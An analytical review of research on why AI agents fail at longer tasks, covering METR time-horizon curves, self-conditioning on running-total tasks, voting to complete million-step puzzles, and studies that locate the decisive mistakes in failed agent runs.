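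Differences between tasks can make a curve shallower but never steeper. A METR curve with a slope of 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazard rate falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply. The same holds for the Weibull curves behind Ord's conclusion that hazard rates decline. A shape of 0.6 for the whole curve shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6.

Repeated runs provide information that single runs don't. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed at length $t$ equals the single-run success rate at length $2^{1/\gamma}t$. On a logarithmic time axis, the two-run curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted left by $1/\gamma$ doublings. The shift is one doubling if the hazard rate is constant, more if it falls and less if it rises. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, the curve doesn't shift.

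To measure the shift, Zhao first fits a log-logistic curve to the single-run success rates. Zhao then finds, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, six successes in eight runs give 30 successful pairs out of 56, or 54%. Finally, Zhao fits a curve with the same slope to these shares and measures how far it lies to the left of the first curve.

Zhao applied this to METR's public records and looked most closely at AIs with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, five of which are in the older data. The table shows the results from pairs of runs that started in different batches. The last column converts the shift into the share of risk that comes from small errors, assuming that impossible subtasks cause the rest, as in the simple model above.

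| AI | Shift in doublings | 95% interval | Implied share of small errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard rate | 1 | | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 | 30% |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 | 35% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 | 18% |

All five intervals lie below 1, which counts against both a constant and a falling hazard rate. The intervals are wide, though, and at their upper ends small errors could still make up 45% to 73% of the risk. For o3 and GPT-5, the single-run curve had already suggested the same conclusion, because its estimated slope was above 1, which is steeper than any mixture of constant hazard rates allows.

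The newer data give weaker support. Using all pairs of runs, nine of the ten leading AIs have intervals below 1. Only five can be tested with pairs from different batches, and three of those have intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks with human timings, none of the ten had an interval below 1. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all AIs in the newer data, the median shift was 0.66 doublings on the full set of tasks, 0.78 on those with human timings and 0.98 on those with estimated times. Part of the result may come from pooling tasks whose lengths METR determined in different ways.

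No interval was entirely above 1 in more than 600 combinations of AI and analysis method. METR's data therefore show no sign that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, although Zhao points out that failing to detect a decline in that risk isn't evidence against one.

### How far to trust the result

The test assumes that, given the task, runs are independent of each other. Runs launched together might share a server fault, which would make them agree more often and make the hazard rate appear to rise, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. A direct check found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but in simulations it detected a modest correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. In the older data, it would take a correlation of at least 0.57 to explain away the result for any of the five AIs.

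The choice of tasks to rerun could also bias the estimate, for example if METR reran hard, long tasks more often than others. The test also assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic. When Zhao instead fitted a curve with no fixed formula, the intervals were too wide to be informative. Zhao also checked the model by estimating the shift from three successes in a row instead of two. The two estimates differed significantly for three of 31 AIs in the older data and five of 20 in the newer data, so the model fits most of the AIs but not all.

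Errors in the recorded human times probably make the estimated shift too large, as they would if each recorded time were the true time plus random error. Correcting for this with METR's estimate of the errors lowered the median shift for the leading AIs from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older data and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer data. Zhao calls this correction exploratory because a different kind of error would leave the shift unchanged, and the correction would then make it too small.

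Zhao didn't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. According to the preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics, wrote the code and drafted the text, and Zhao checked the proofs and results.

### Compounding errors, or human time as a loose measure of difficulty

Suppose the estimates are right. Zhao offers two explanations, and METR's data can't choose between them.

In the first explanation, the risk really rises as a run goes on, because early errors lead to later ones. Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more mistakes when their context already contains some would fit this. The step-counting account would then have to change, since errors would no longer be independent. But this explanation also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a whole one-hour task. METR's tasks aren't built that way, and METR never observes one task at two lengths.

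The rise would also have to be very steep. A shift of 0.4 doublings means $\gamma$ is 2.5, so the hazard rate grows as the length to the power of 1.5. An agent would be about 30 times as likely to fail in the hundredth minute of a task as in the tenth. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a shift of 0.24, the factor would be over 1,000. Compounding errors could account for some of this, but it's hard to believe they account for all of it.

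The other explanation is that human time tracks difficulty only loosely. A task that takes people twice as long may be far more than twice as risky for an agent, because the extra time tends to bring harder subtasks as well as more of them. Or two tasks of the same length may differ in whether they contain a subtask the agent can't do. Neither possibility requires the agent to become more error-prone during a run. Random variation in difficulty wouldn't be enough by itself, however. If each task had a constant hazard rate and the mix of rates were the same at every length, the shift would still be exactly one doubling. The mix has to change with length, as it does when impossible subtasks turn up at random, because a short task then usually has none and a very long one almost certainly has several.

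Independent evidence also suggests that the time a task takes humans is only loosely linked to its difficulty for agents. In METR's post on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on freelance programming jobs and what the jobs paid, which should roughly reflect the hours they take. He doesn't know why. Horizons for using a computer by sight are also 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, partly because models perceive images poorly. If one kind of requirement can matter that much, two software tasks of equal length could also differ greatly in difficulty when only one requires something the agent can't do.

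The second explanation seems to me the more likely source of most of the effect, mainly because the first needs such a steep rise.

Deciding between these explanations requires repeated runs of the same task, cut off at several lengths, and METR's data can't substitute for such runs. Zhao suggests inserting errors into some of them to separate differences between tasks from the effects of earlier mistakes and recovery.

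## What happens when a task gets longer but its steps get no harder?

Researchers can't separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of harder ones in METR's data, but they can in artificial tasks, where they choose the number of steps. If every step is the same simple operation and the model knows from the start what to do, a decline in success should come from the number of steps, or from something that happens to the model as it works through them, rather than from a harder subtask later on.

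### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task of this kind. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between -99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it receives one or more of the words, looks up their values, adds them to its running total and reports the new total. Since the dictionary provides the knowledge and the list of words provides the plan, the model only has to handle execution, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen.

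Later steps tend to be a little harder, because the total drifts away from zero and larger numbers are harder to add. But after 100 words, the total is typically still in the hundreds.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its conversations by turn 15. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

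Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though most of the models were already almost perfect on the first turn and would have scored about the same on a benchmark of single steps. Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per model family, so they didn't fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the gains from size were shrinking.

The researchers also looked for a part of the task that was hard by itself, but found none. Models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers, even over long conversations. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The errors seem to come from keeping track of the total while doing something else. Testing an agent on each part of a task separately can therefore miss a cause of failure that appears only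 when the parts are combined.

Counting badly formatted answers as mistakes complicates the results. Sinha and colleagues put the share of these at around 10% overall and considered that low. It isn't negligible next to arithmetic errors of a few percent per turn, though smaller models produced more of the badly formatted answers.

### Why later turns go wrong more often

Accuracy per turn fell as the conversations went on, whereas the product rule assumes a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over in the total don't explain the drop.

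The model might do worse because its context (the text it has to take into account) was getting longer, or because the context contained its own mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since the first turn came from the length of the context. Accuracy did decline in that case, and it declined further as the researchers inserted more errors.

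Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

Larger models largely stayed accurate over many turns when their history was correct. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But the accuracy of these three models still fell when their history contained errors.

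However, self-conditioning can't explain a model's *first* mistake, because the context contains none of its errors until then. Sinha and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure after one mistake. Something else, such as the growing context or the difficulty of tracking the total, must therefore have caused Qwen3-32B's success rate to fall below 50% within 15 turns.

Self-conditioning should matter in tasks where an agent can repair its mistakes, because it makes those repairs harder. In the earlier three-state model of recovery, an agent that repairs half of its mistakes has a 50% horizon only a fifth as long as that of an agent that repairs 90%.

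Models stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues removed older errors by keeping only the most recent turns in the context. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but an agent in the middle of a software project needs some of its earlier work. Asking models to check their own answers helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reason before answering barely benefited, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

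### What reasoning models changed

Those reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the harness deletes their reasoning after each one. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

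Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. Gemma3 models still got worse when their history contained errors. This test is harder to interpret because changing an old answer makes it contradict the reasoning before it, so the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning to match.

This weakens self-conditioning as an explanation of why, by Zhao's estimate, the risk of failure rises steeply during METR's tasks. Three of the AIs Zhao examined most closely, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, all reason before they answer. But the Qwen3 result comes from sums, and self-conditioning might still affect these AIs during agentic work, where an agent sees its earlier commands and half-finished files and can't simply ignore them.

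Without reasoning, no model could add more than six numbers in a single response with 80% accuracy. The next table shows how far four leading models of 2025 got with reasoning, and the error rate per step this implies if every step was equally likely to fail.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
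| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A list of numbers doesn't have to be added in order, so a model could in principle learn to add many of them in parallel rather than one at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply chains of 2×2 matrices, which is believed to be harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar. Without reasoning, models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and with it they managed much longer chains.

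### A million steps without an error

At one error per 9,800 steps, a task of about a million steps would have about 107 errors on average, which is far too many. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed such a task with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering.

One test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that write out the whole solution in one response usually succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always fail with more.

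Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. No call contained any other moves, which rules out self-conditioning. One wrong move would still ruin the solution, so they used voting to stop errors from accumulating.

At each step, their system keeps asking for answers until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is independently correct with probability $p$, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. This is then the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one is ahead by a fixed amount, and the correct answer wins with probability

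$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a single answer is wrong 1% of the time, requiring an answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million. The product rule still applies, using this lower rate.

Voting costs about $k/(2p-1)$ answers per step. The table shows what it takes to have a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle.

| Chance that a single answer is wrong | Lead needed ($k$) | Average answers per step |
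|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The total number of answers grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. The lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, $s$, so the total grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. With a 1% error rate, a lead of three is enough for a thousand steps and a lead of six is enough for a billion.

Voting on longer stretches of work would take an impractical amount of computation. At the same error rate, a model that writes out 1,000 moves at once gets all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts. The system would need several correct attempts before that version could win a vote.

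In a preliminary test of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in two independent runs. Meyerson and colleagues then required a move to lead by three votes before their system accepted it, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The same model could already make each move, but without voting, its rare mistakes would have spoiled the result. This clearly shows that accumulated errors alone can cause failure on a long task.

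### What voting needs in order to work

The method relied on Meyerson and colleagues to supply the strategy and decide what counted as a step. It also relied on the puzzle being simple enough that one short list of disks could describe everything relevant about the past. Votes had to match exactly, which is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two correct programs rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but this would add another source of error.

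A short computer program also solves the Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to test execution, not find solutions. Still, the example shows how much a task's length depends on the tools available. A person moving the disks by hand at one move per second would need 12 days, but could perhaps write the program in a few minutes.

The most important condition is that the correct answer be more common than any wrong one, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gets a step right in only 40% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. Accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes lowers the chance of getting the step right to 23%. With a required lead of ten, the chance is below 2%.

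This may explain why voting improved Gemma3-12B only marginally in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. They gave the model two words per turn and took a majority vote over many answers, using as much text in total as step-by-step reasoning would have needed. Without reasoning, the model couldn't reliably do two steps in one turn, so the correct total was often not the most common answer. All the answers were also generated from the same conversation, which contained the same earlier mistakes.

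Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a few steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason. One took 18 rounds of voting. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and asked again, which removed many of the errors that the votes shared.

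### Hard steps in an equally simple puzzle

The same approach fails on another puzzle with simple rules. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces on a one-dimensional board must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave reasoning models the optimal strategy for this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, and asked for one move at a time.

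OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step in Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping with 12 or more pieces on each side, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few. GPT-5.2 had steps like this at 15 pieces. Extra votes didn't help, because the model kept choosing the same wrong move. When asked for one move at a time, o4-mini couldn't get beyond 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves, while voting had enabled the weaker gpt-4.1-mini to complete more than a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

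The two puzzles suggest that voting on each step can distinguish the two accounts. Voting should remove nearly all failures caused by rare, scattered slips, but it leaves in place or worsens those caused by a step that the model usually gets wrong. Most of the Tower of Hanoi fits the first case, and Checkers Jumping eventually fits the second, although every move in both follows from a strategy in the prompt. Steps can therefore differ in difficulty for the model even when the rules stay the same.

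Pushkin and Abbé compared where different models made their errors at 13 pieces, and found that each model had largely its own set of hard steps. The steps therefore don't fit well on a single scale of difficulty, and a model might get past its own hard steps by handing them to another model.

Even for one model, the difficulty of a step can depend on what comes just before it. GPT-5.2 usually got some moves wrong when they came first in a sequence but could make them correctly in the middle of one. On larger puzzles, it did better when it could make several moves in a row than when it had to stop after each one. Pushkin and Abbé see this as beneficial self-conditioning, since a correct first move made correct later moves more likely.

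Their method uses this effect. When a model's answers for a single move differ, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and from recent ones, and the method takes a vote across the overlapping plans. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on average but more accurate at its hardest steps. It could then solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. So splitting a task into the smallest possible steps isn't always best, because a model can sometimes detect a bad move only by working out the moves that follow.

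Difficulty may also grow with the size of the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed stable as they added disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), however, tested a reasoning model that solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of 3 to 10 disks in stages, with ten trials for each size. The model tended to write more text per stage in larger puzzles, which suggests that each stage was more demanding. Both findings could be right, since a model can write more about a crowded position without getting it wrong more often.

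### Longer videos and longer programming problems

In the puzzles, length means the number of steps, but other tasks can get longer without requiring more steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared length and success on existing benchmarks, and found very little relationship between the two for questions about videos.

On the Video-MME benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times as long, so if every minute had carried the same risk of a fatal error, the model would have done no better than guessing on them. On LongVideoBench, where videos last from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's score fell by only 10% between the shortest group and the longest. Models usually did slightly worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on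 videos of 15 to 60 seconds.

Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed to answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise.

METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more basic steps. A question might require a model to compare two scenes, whether they are ten seconds or forty minutes apart. If so, both the step-counting and hardest-subtask accounts can explain why success barely falls as videos get longer, because the number of steps stays the same and finding and comparing the scenes gets little harder. The video results are evidence against any view that the amount of material alone causes failure.

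As the estimated time a person would need for a task increases, success falls much more steeply on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, than on METR's own tasks, where each doubling of that time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's longer problems are also harder in other ways. For example, a problem might take longer because it requires a cleverer algorithm rather than a longer program.

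METR also suggests that where human time predicts failure well, the reason may be that longer tasks have more steps and an agent must get all of them right. That inference is risky because the link between time and failure is unusually strong on LiveCodeBench, where METR doubts that extra steps are the cause. Neither comparison tested the same problem at different lengths. They show that human time can reflect the number of steps, their difficulty, or both, and that the mixture varies by kind of task.

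### Lengthening realistic tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* comes closer to lengthening ordinary agentic tasks under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, *HORIZON*, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The designers lengthen a task by inserting necessary steps, such as an additional permission check or a filter on a database query, or by combining several tasks into one. Each level includes the tasks from the level below and adds longer ones. The designers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 three times on every task, and collected more than 3,100 runs from these and other models in the same families.

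Success rates fell in all four areas. They typically held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply towards zero. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on websites, and later for agents working with operating systems and databases. The robots' success rates fell quickly from the start. After the sharp drop began, the gap between the two models narrowed everywhere except in the robot tasks.

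If every added subtask carried the same risk, the largest drop in success would come first. An agent that completes each subtask 80% of the time would complete two in a row 64% of the time, three 51% and four 41%. A plateau followed by a collapse therefore means that later extensions carry more risk than earlier ones. The study's introduction nevertheless attributes such collapses to small errors that compound. Its example is a robot that reliably moves one cube but fails completely at three actions in a row. Even a 5% success rate on a three-step task would require each step to fail at least 63% of the time, which is not a small error rate.

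The extensions probably make the tasks harder as well as longer, because combining goals creates extra work. For example, an agent that stacks cubes and then aligns spheres may have to check that it hasn't knocked the cubes over. Planning errors and forgotten instructions are prominent in the study's classification of failures, which fits this interpretation.

One can measure this extra difficulty by comparing the success rate on a combined task with the product of the success rates on its parts. Pushkin and Abbé recount that Press and colleagues did this in 2023 for questions that combine two facts. Models did worse on the combined questions than the product predicted, and larger models didn't close the gap. Combining things that a model can do therefore adds difficulty beyond the task's length and the difficulty of its separate parts.

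Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading another team's annotations of failed runs. They counted runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, which resembled self-conditioning, and estimated that these made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent stuck on a subtask it can't do will also repeat itself, so some of these runs may have failed because of a hard subtask instead. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective, and that doing well at running totals is necessary but not sufficient for real work.

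The experiments with numbers and puzzles show that errors accumulate even when every step is easy and the plan is known. They don't show how often this makes agents fail at realistic tasks, where the agent also has to work out the steps. For example, an agent that has to make a trading tool thirty times as fast must work out for itself which edits to make.

GPT-5 made about one error per 9,800 steps when keeping running totals. By a rough calculation, an agent with that error rate would need about 6,800 such steps to fail half the time. David Rein estimates that agents took at most about 50 actions on METR's longer tasks. For such errors alone to make half the runs fail, each action would have to contain around 135 steps, any of which could ruin the run. A model that reasons at length before acting might take that many steps, but many of them would be redundant or easy to repair. Such slips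 probably account for only part of the failures, unless the individual steps of software work are much more error-prone than adding two-digit numbers.

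## At which steps do real runs go wrong?

In a puzzle, an experimenter can check every move against the correct one, but realistic tasks don't have a known correct move at each step. Researchers instead read the records of failed runs and judge where each went wrong, or restart the agent from points along a failed run to see whether it can still succeed.

If every step carries the same independent risk, failures should be scattered over the whole task. Suppose an agent completes a share $S$ of its runs. The share of its failures that happen within the first fraction $x$ of the task is then

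$$\frac{1-S^x}{1-S}$$

If every step is equally likely to fail, an agent that succeeds half the time will have half of its failures in the first 42% of the task, and one that succeeds 10% of the time will have half in the first 26%. Early failures on long tasks therefore don't show that the first steps are unusually risky.

A hard subtask should stop different runs of the same task at the same step. That step could be anywhere in the task, so failures from many tasks would still look scattered when plotted together.

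### Counting the steps an agent completes

Failures are easiest to locate when the task itself records progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated computer network that an agent must work through in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. If it had the same chance $p$ of completing each step, and a failed step ended the run, then

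$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = 16$$

which gives a $p$ of about 95.3%. The agent would complete all 32 steps in about 22% of runs. About a third of runs would stop within the first eight steps, and no single step would stop more than 5% of them.

One step that the agent can never complete could produce the same average. If the agent always completed the first 16 steps and never the seventeenth, every run would end with exactly 16. Knowing where a few runs stopped would be enough to distinguish this from equal risk at every step, because under equal risk, five runs would all fail at the same step only about once in a million times. The number of full completions is weaker evidence. Under equal risk, ten runs would include no full completions 9% of the time, and that result would also be likely if the later steps were riskier than the earlier ones.

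### Where annotators place the mistake

Few tasks record progress this way, so most studies rely on someone reading the run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, where agents type commands into a terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and chose the final labels. They marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). The runs had a median length of 27 steps.

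For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had two people independently mark the earliest mistake in each of 2,518 runs, with a third settling disagreements. They released some of these labeled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Wang and colleagues instead had Claude read 95 failed runs and record the earliest fault that led to the failure in each. They did not have people label the same runs by the same rules, but 88 of the runs came from Who&When, a public dataset of 184 failures in which people had already marked a decisive step.

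| Study | Failed runs | Labels by | Typical position of the mistake |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, terminal tasks | 1,184 | AI draft, people decide | step 7 of 27 |
| Rahman and colleagues, terminal tasks | 541 | people | step 7 of 24 |
| Rahman and colleagues, software repair | 306 | people | step 14 of 23 |
| Wang and colleagues, mostly question answering | 95 | AI | 18% of the way through |

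The first two rows aren't independent confirmations, since both studies use Terminal-Bench and share five models.

An equal risk of failure at every step could produce most of these positions. Step 7 of 27 is 26% of the way through, which is where equal risk would put the median failure for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. The agents on Terminal-Bench succeeded in about a third of all runs, but the harder tasks accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. Step 14 of 23 is past the halfway point, where equal risk never puts the median failure. However, the failed repair runs were shorter than the successful ones, and step 14 is 42% of the successful runs' median length of 33.5 steps.

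None of these figures shows whether runs of one task fail at the same place. Zhao and colleagues have suitable data, because they ran seven models in three harnesses on 89 tasks, for up to 21 runs per task. They compare these 21 systems by success rate and by cause of failure, but not by which part of a given task they failed at. To make that comparison, someone would have to match the runs by subtask rather than by step number, since one agent may reach a subtask at step 5 and another at step 20.

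Many failures also cannot be traced to a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues found no such mistake in 588 runs, or 43% of those that failed, and left these runs out of their analysis of what follows a first mistake. Wang and colleagues found that in 34 of their 95 runs, a second, causally independent fault also contributed to the failure.

### A small early error can look like a late obstacle

In one run on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it entered a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built every page in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and learned that it wasn't in one. The unchecked command at step 2 caused the problem, but someone who read only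 the end of the run might conclude that the agent couldn't handle version control.

Annotators disagree about how far back to trace a failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the fault that Wang and colleagues recorded came before the human-labelled decisive step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. In the 37 runs where their fault came earlier, the agent's plan or notes usually already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

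Some disagreements involve runs that ended for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. In 26 of the 58 longer, hand-built runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators blamed an agent that wasn't handling the blocked request. Neither account of failure covers these crashes, but they still lower the success rate on long tasks because a longer run makes more requests that a filter could block.

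The definition of a decisive mistake can also favour the small-errors account, because it can blame an early slip when a later subtask was too hard for the agent. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have led to success. Suppose an agent makes a careless slip at step 5 and would have met a subtask beyond its ability at step 20. The definition assumes that everything after the corrected slip goes well, so it picks step 5, even though the agent would have failed at step 20 anyway.

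### Restarting the agent from points along a failed run

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by letting the agent itself finish the run. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in each run, and restarted the agent several times from each point. The share of restarts that succeed estimates the agent's remaining chance of success at that point. This chance starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, and the mistake that matters occurs where it falls.

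The agent was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, in a simple harness that allowed it 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each and solved 77 of them every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues drew their failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times. They measured 47 runs, with an average of 331 restarts per run.

In one of these runs, 9 of 32 restarts from before step 6 succeeded. At step 6, the agent ran an ordinary file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. None of the 32 restarts from after that step succeeded.

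Sudden losses like this were in the minority. Shen and colleagues called a loss sudden if a single drop accounted for at least half of it, which was true of 17 of the 47 runs. In the other 30, the chance of success fell in several smaller drops. They repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found 20 sudden and 40 gradual losses.

The simplest versions of the hardest-subtask and step-counting accounts both predict sudden losses, so a sudden loss doesn't favor either one. If one fatal error ruins a run, the chance of success falls to zero at that step, whether the error was a random slip or a failure at a hard subtask. The accounts differ on whether another run of the same task would fail at the same step, and the main analysis doesn't compare runs in that way. In a gradual loss, the agent made several decisions that each left it somewhat worse off, but none was fatal. This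 resembles an accumulation of small errors, but it doesn't fit the product rule, which treats every error as fatal.

The losses were also uneven. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the loss, although runs on these tasks lasted about 61 steps on average. Sampling noise and the gaps between restart points probably inflate that share. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on their measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

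Part of the gradual decline comes from the step limit. An agent restarted at step 60 had only 40 steps left, so its chance of success could fall even if it had done nothing wrong. Of ten runs retested with the full 100 steps, eight kept the same classification as sudden or gradual. The limit matters more for the weaker model, which used up its remaining steps in 58% of restarts.

The selection of tasks also limits what the experiment can show about hard subtasks. A task that includes a subtask the agent can never do would be among the 28 tasks it always failed, where its chance of success can't fall any lower. The results therefore apply only to tasks the agent can sometimes complete, and an impossible subtask can't explain its failures on those.

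On those tasks, failure often depended on the path the agent happened to take. Shen and colleagues chose a point in each of 30 failed runs where starting over looked better than continuing, then launched 240 fresh runs limited to the number of steps remaining. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, while continuing would have succeeded about 26% of the time. The agent could often do the task, but once it had taken a wrong path, it was less likely to succeed by trying to recover than by starting over.

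### Most labelled mistakes didn't change the outcome measurably

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, using the same instructions as Rahman and colleagues. They then measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. It didn't fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still didn't fall at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps tested. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

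Some of the two thirds of labelled mistakes that appeared harmless may still have done harm. The estimates used as few as 16 restarts on each side of the step, and with that few, a true loss of five percentage points would show up as no loss or a gain roughly 40% of the time. The experiment can reliably detect a single large failure, but it would miss many of the small losses that a step-counting explanation might involve.

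The labels seem to mark the step where a mistake becomes visible. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step, the one with the largest drop, came at or before the agent's first edit. Most of these steps were reads or searches, after which the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. The models tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated the diagnosis in full or wrote it into the code. The positions in the annotation studies should therefore be treated as approximate, and the share of early failures could be even higher than those studies suggest.

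### How often agents recover

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. This figure leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover. If every failed run contained at least one error, about 430 of the roughly 1,620 runs with an error succeeded, or 27%. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that 30.5% of runs containing a mistake still solved the task.

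Recovery depends heavily on the kind of work. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task after a mistake 72% of the time in software repair, but only 19% of the time in terminal tasks. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a software project often has tests that expose a wrong fix. In both fields, agents that acknowledged the mistake recovered at a rate within two percentage points of those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery results directional because they come from smaller samples.

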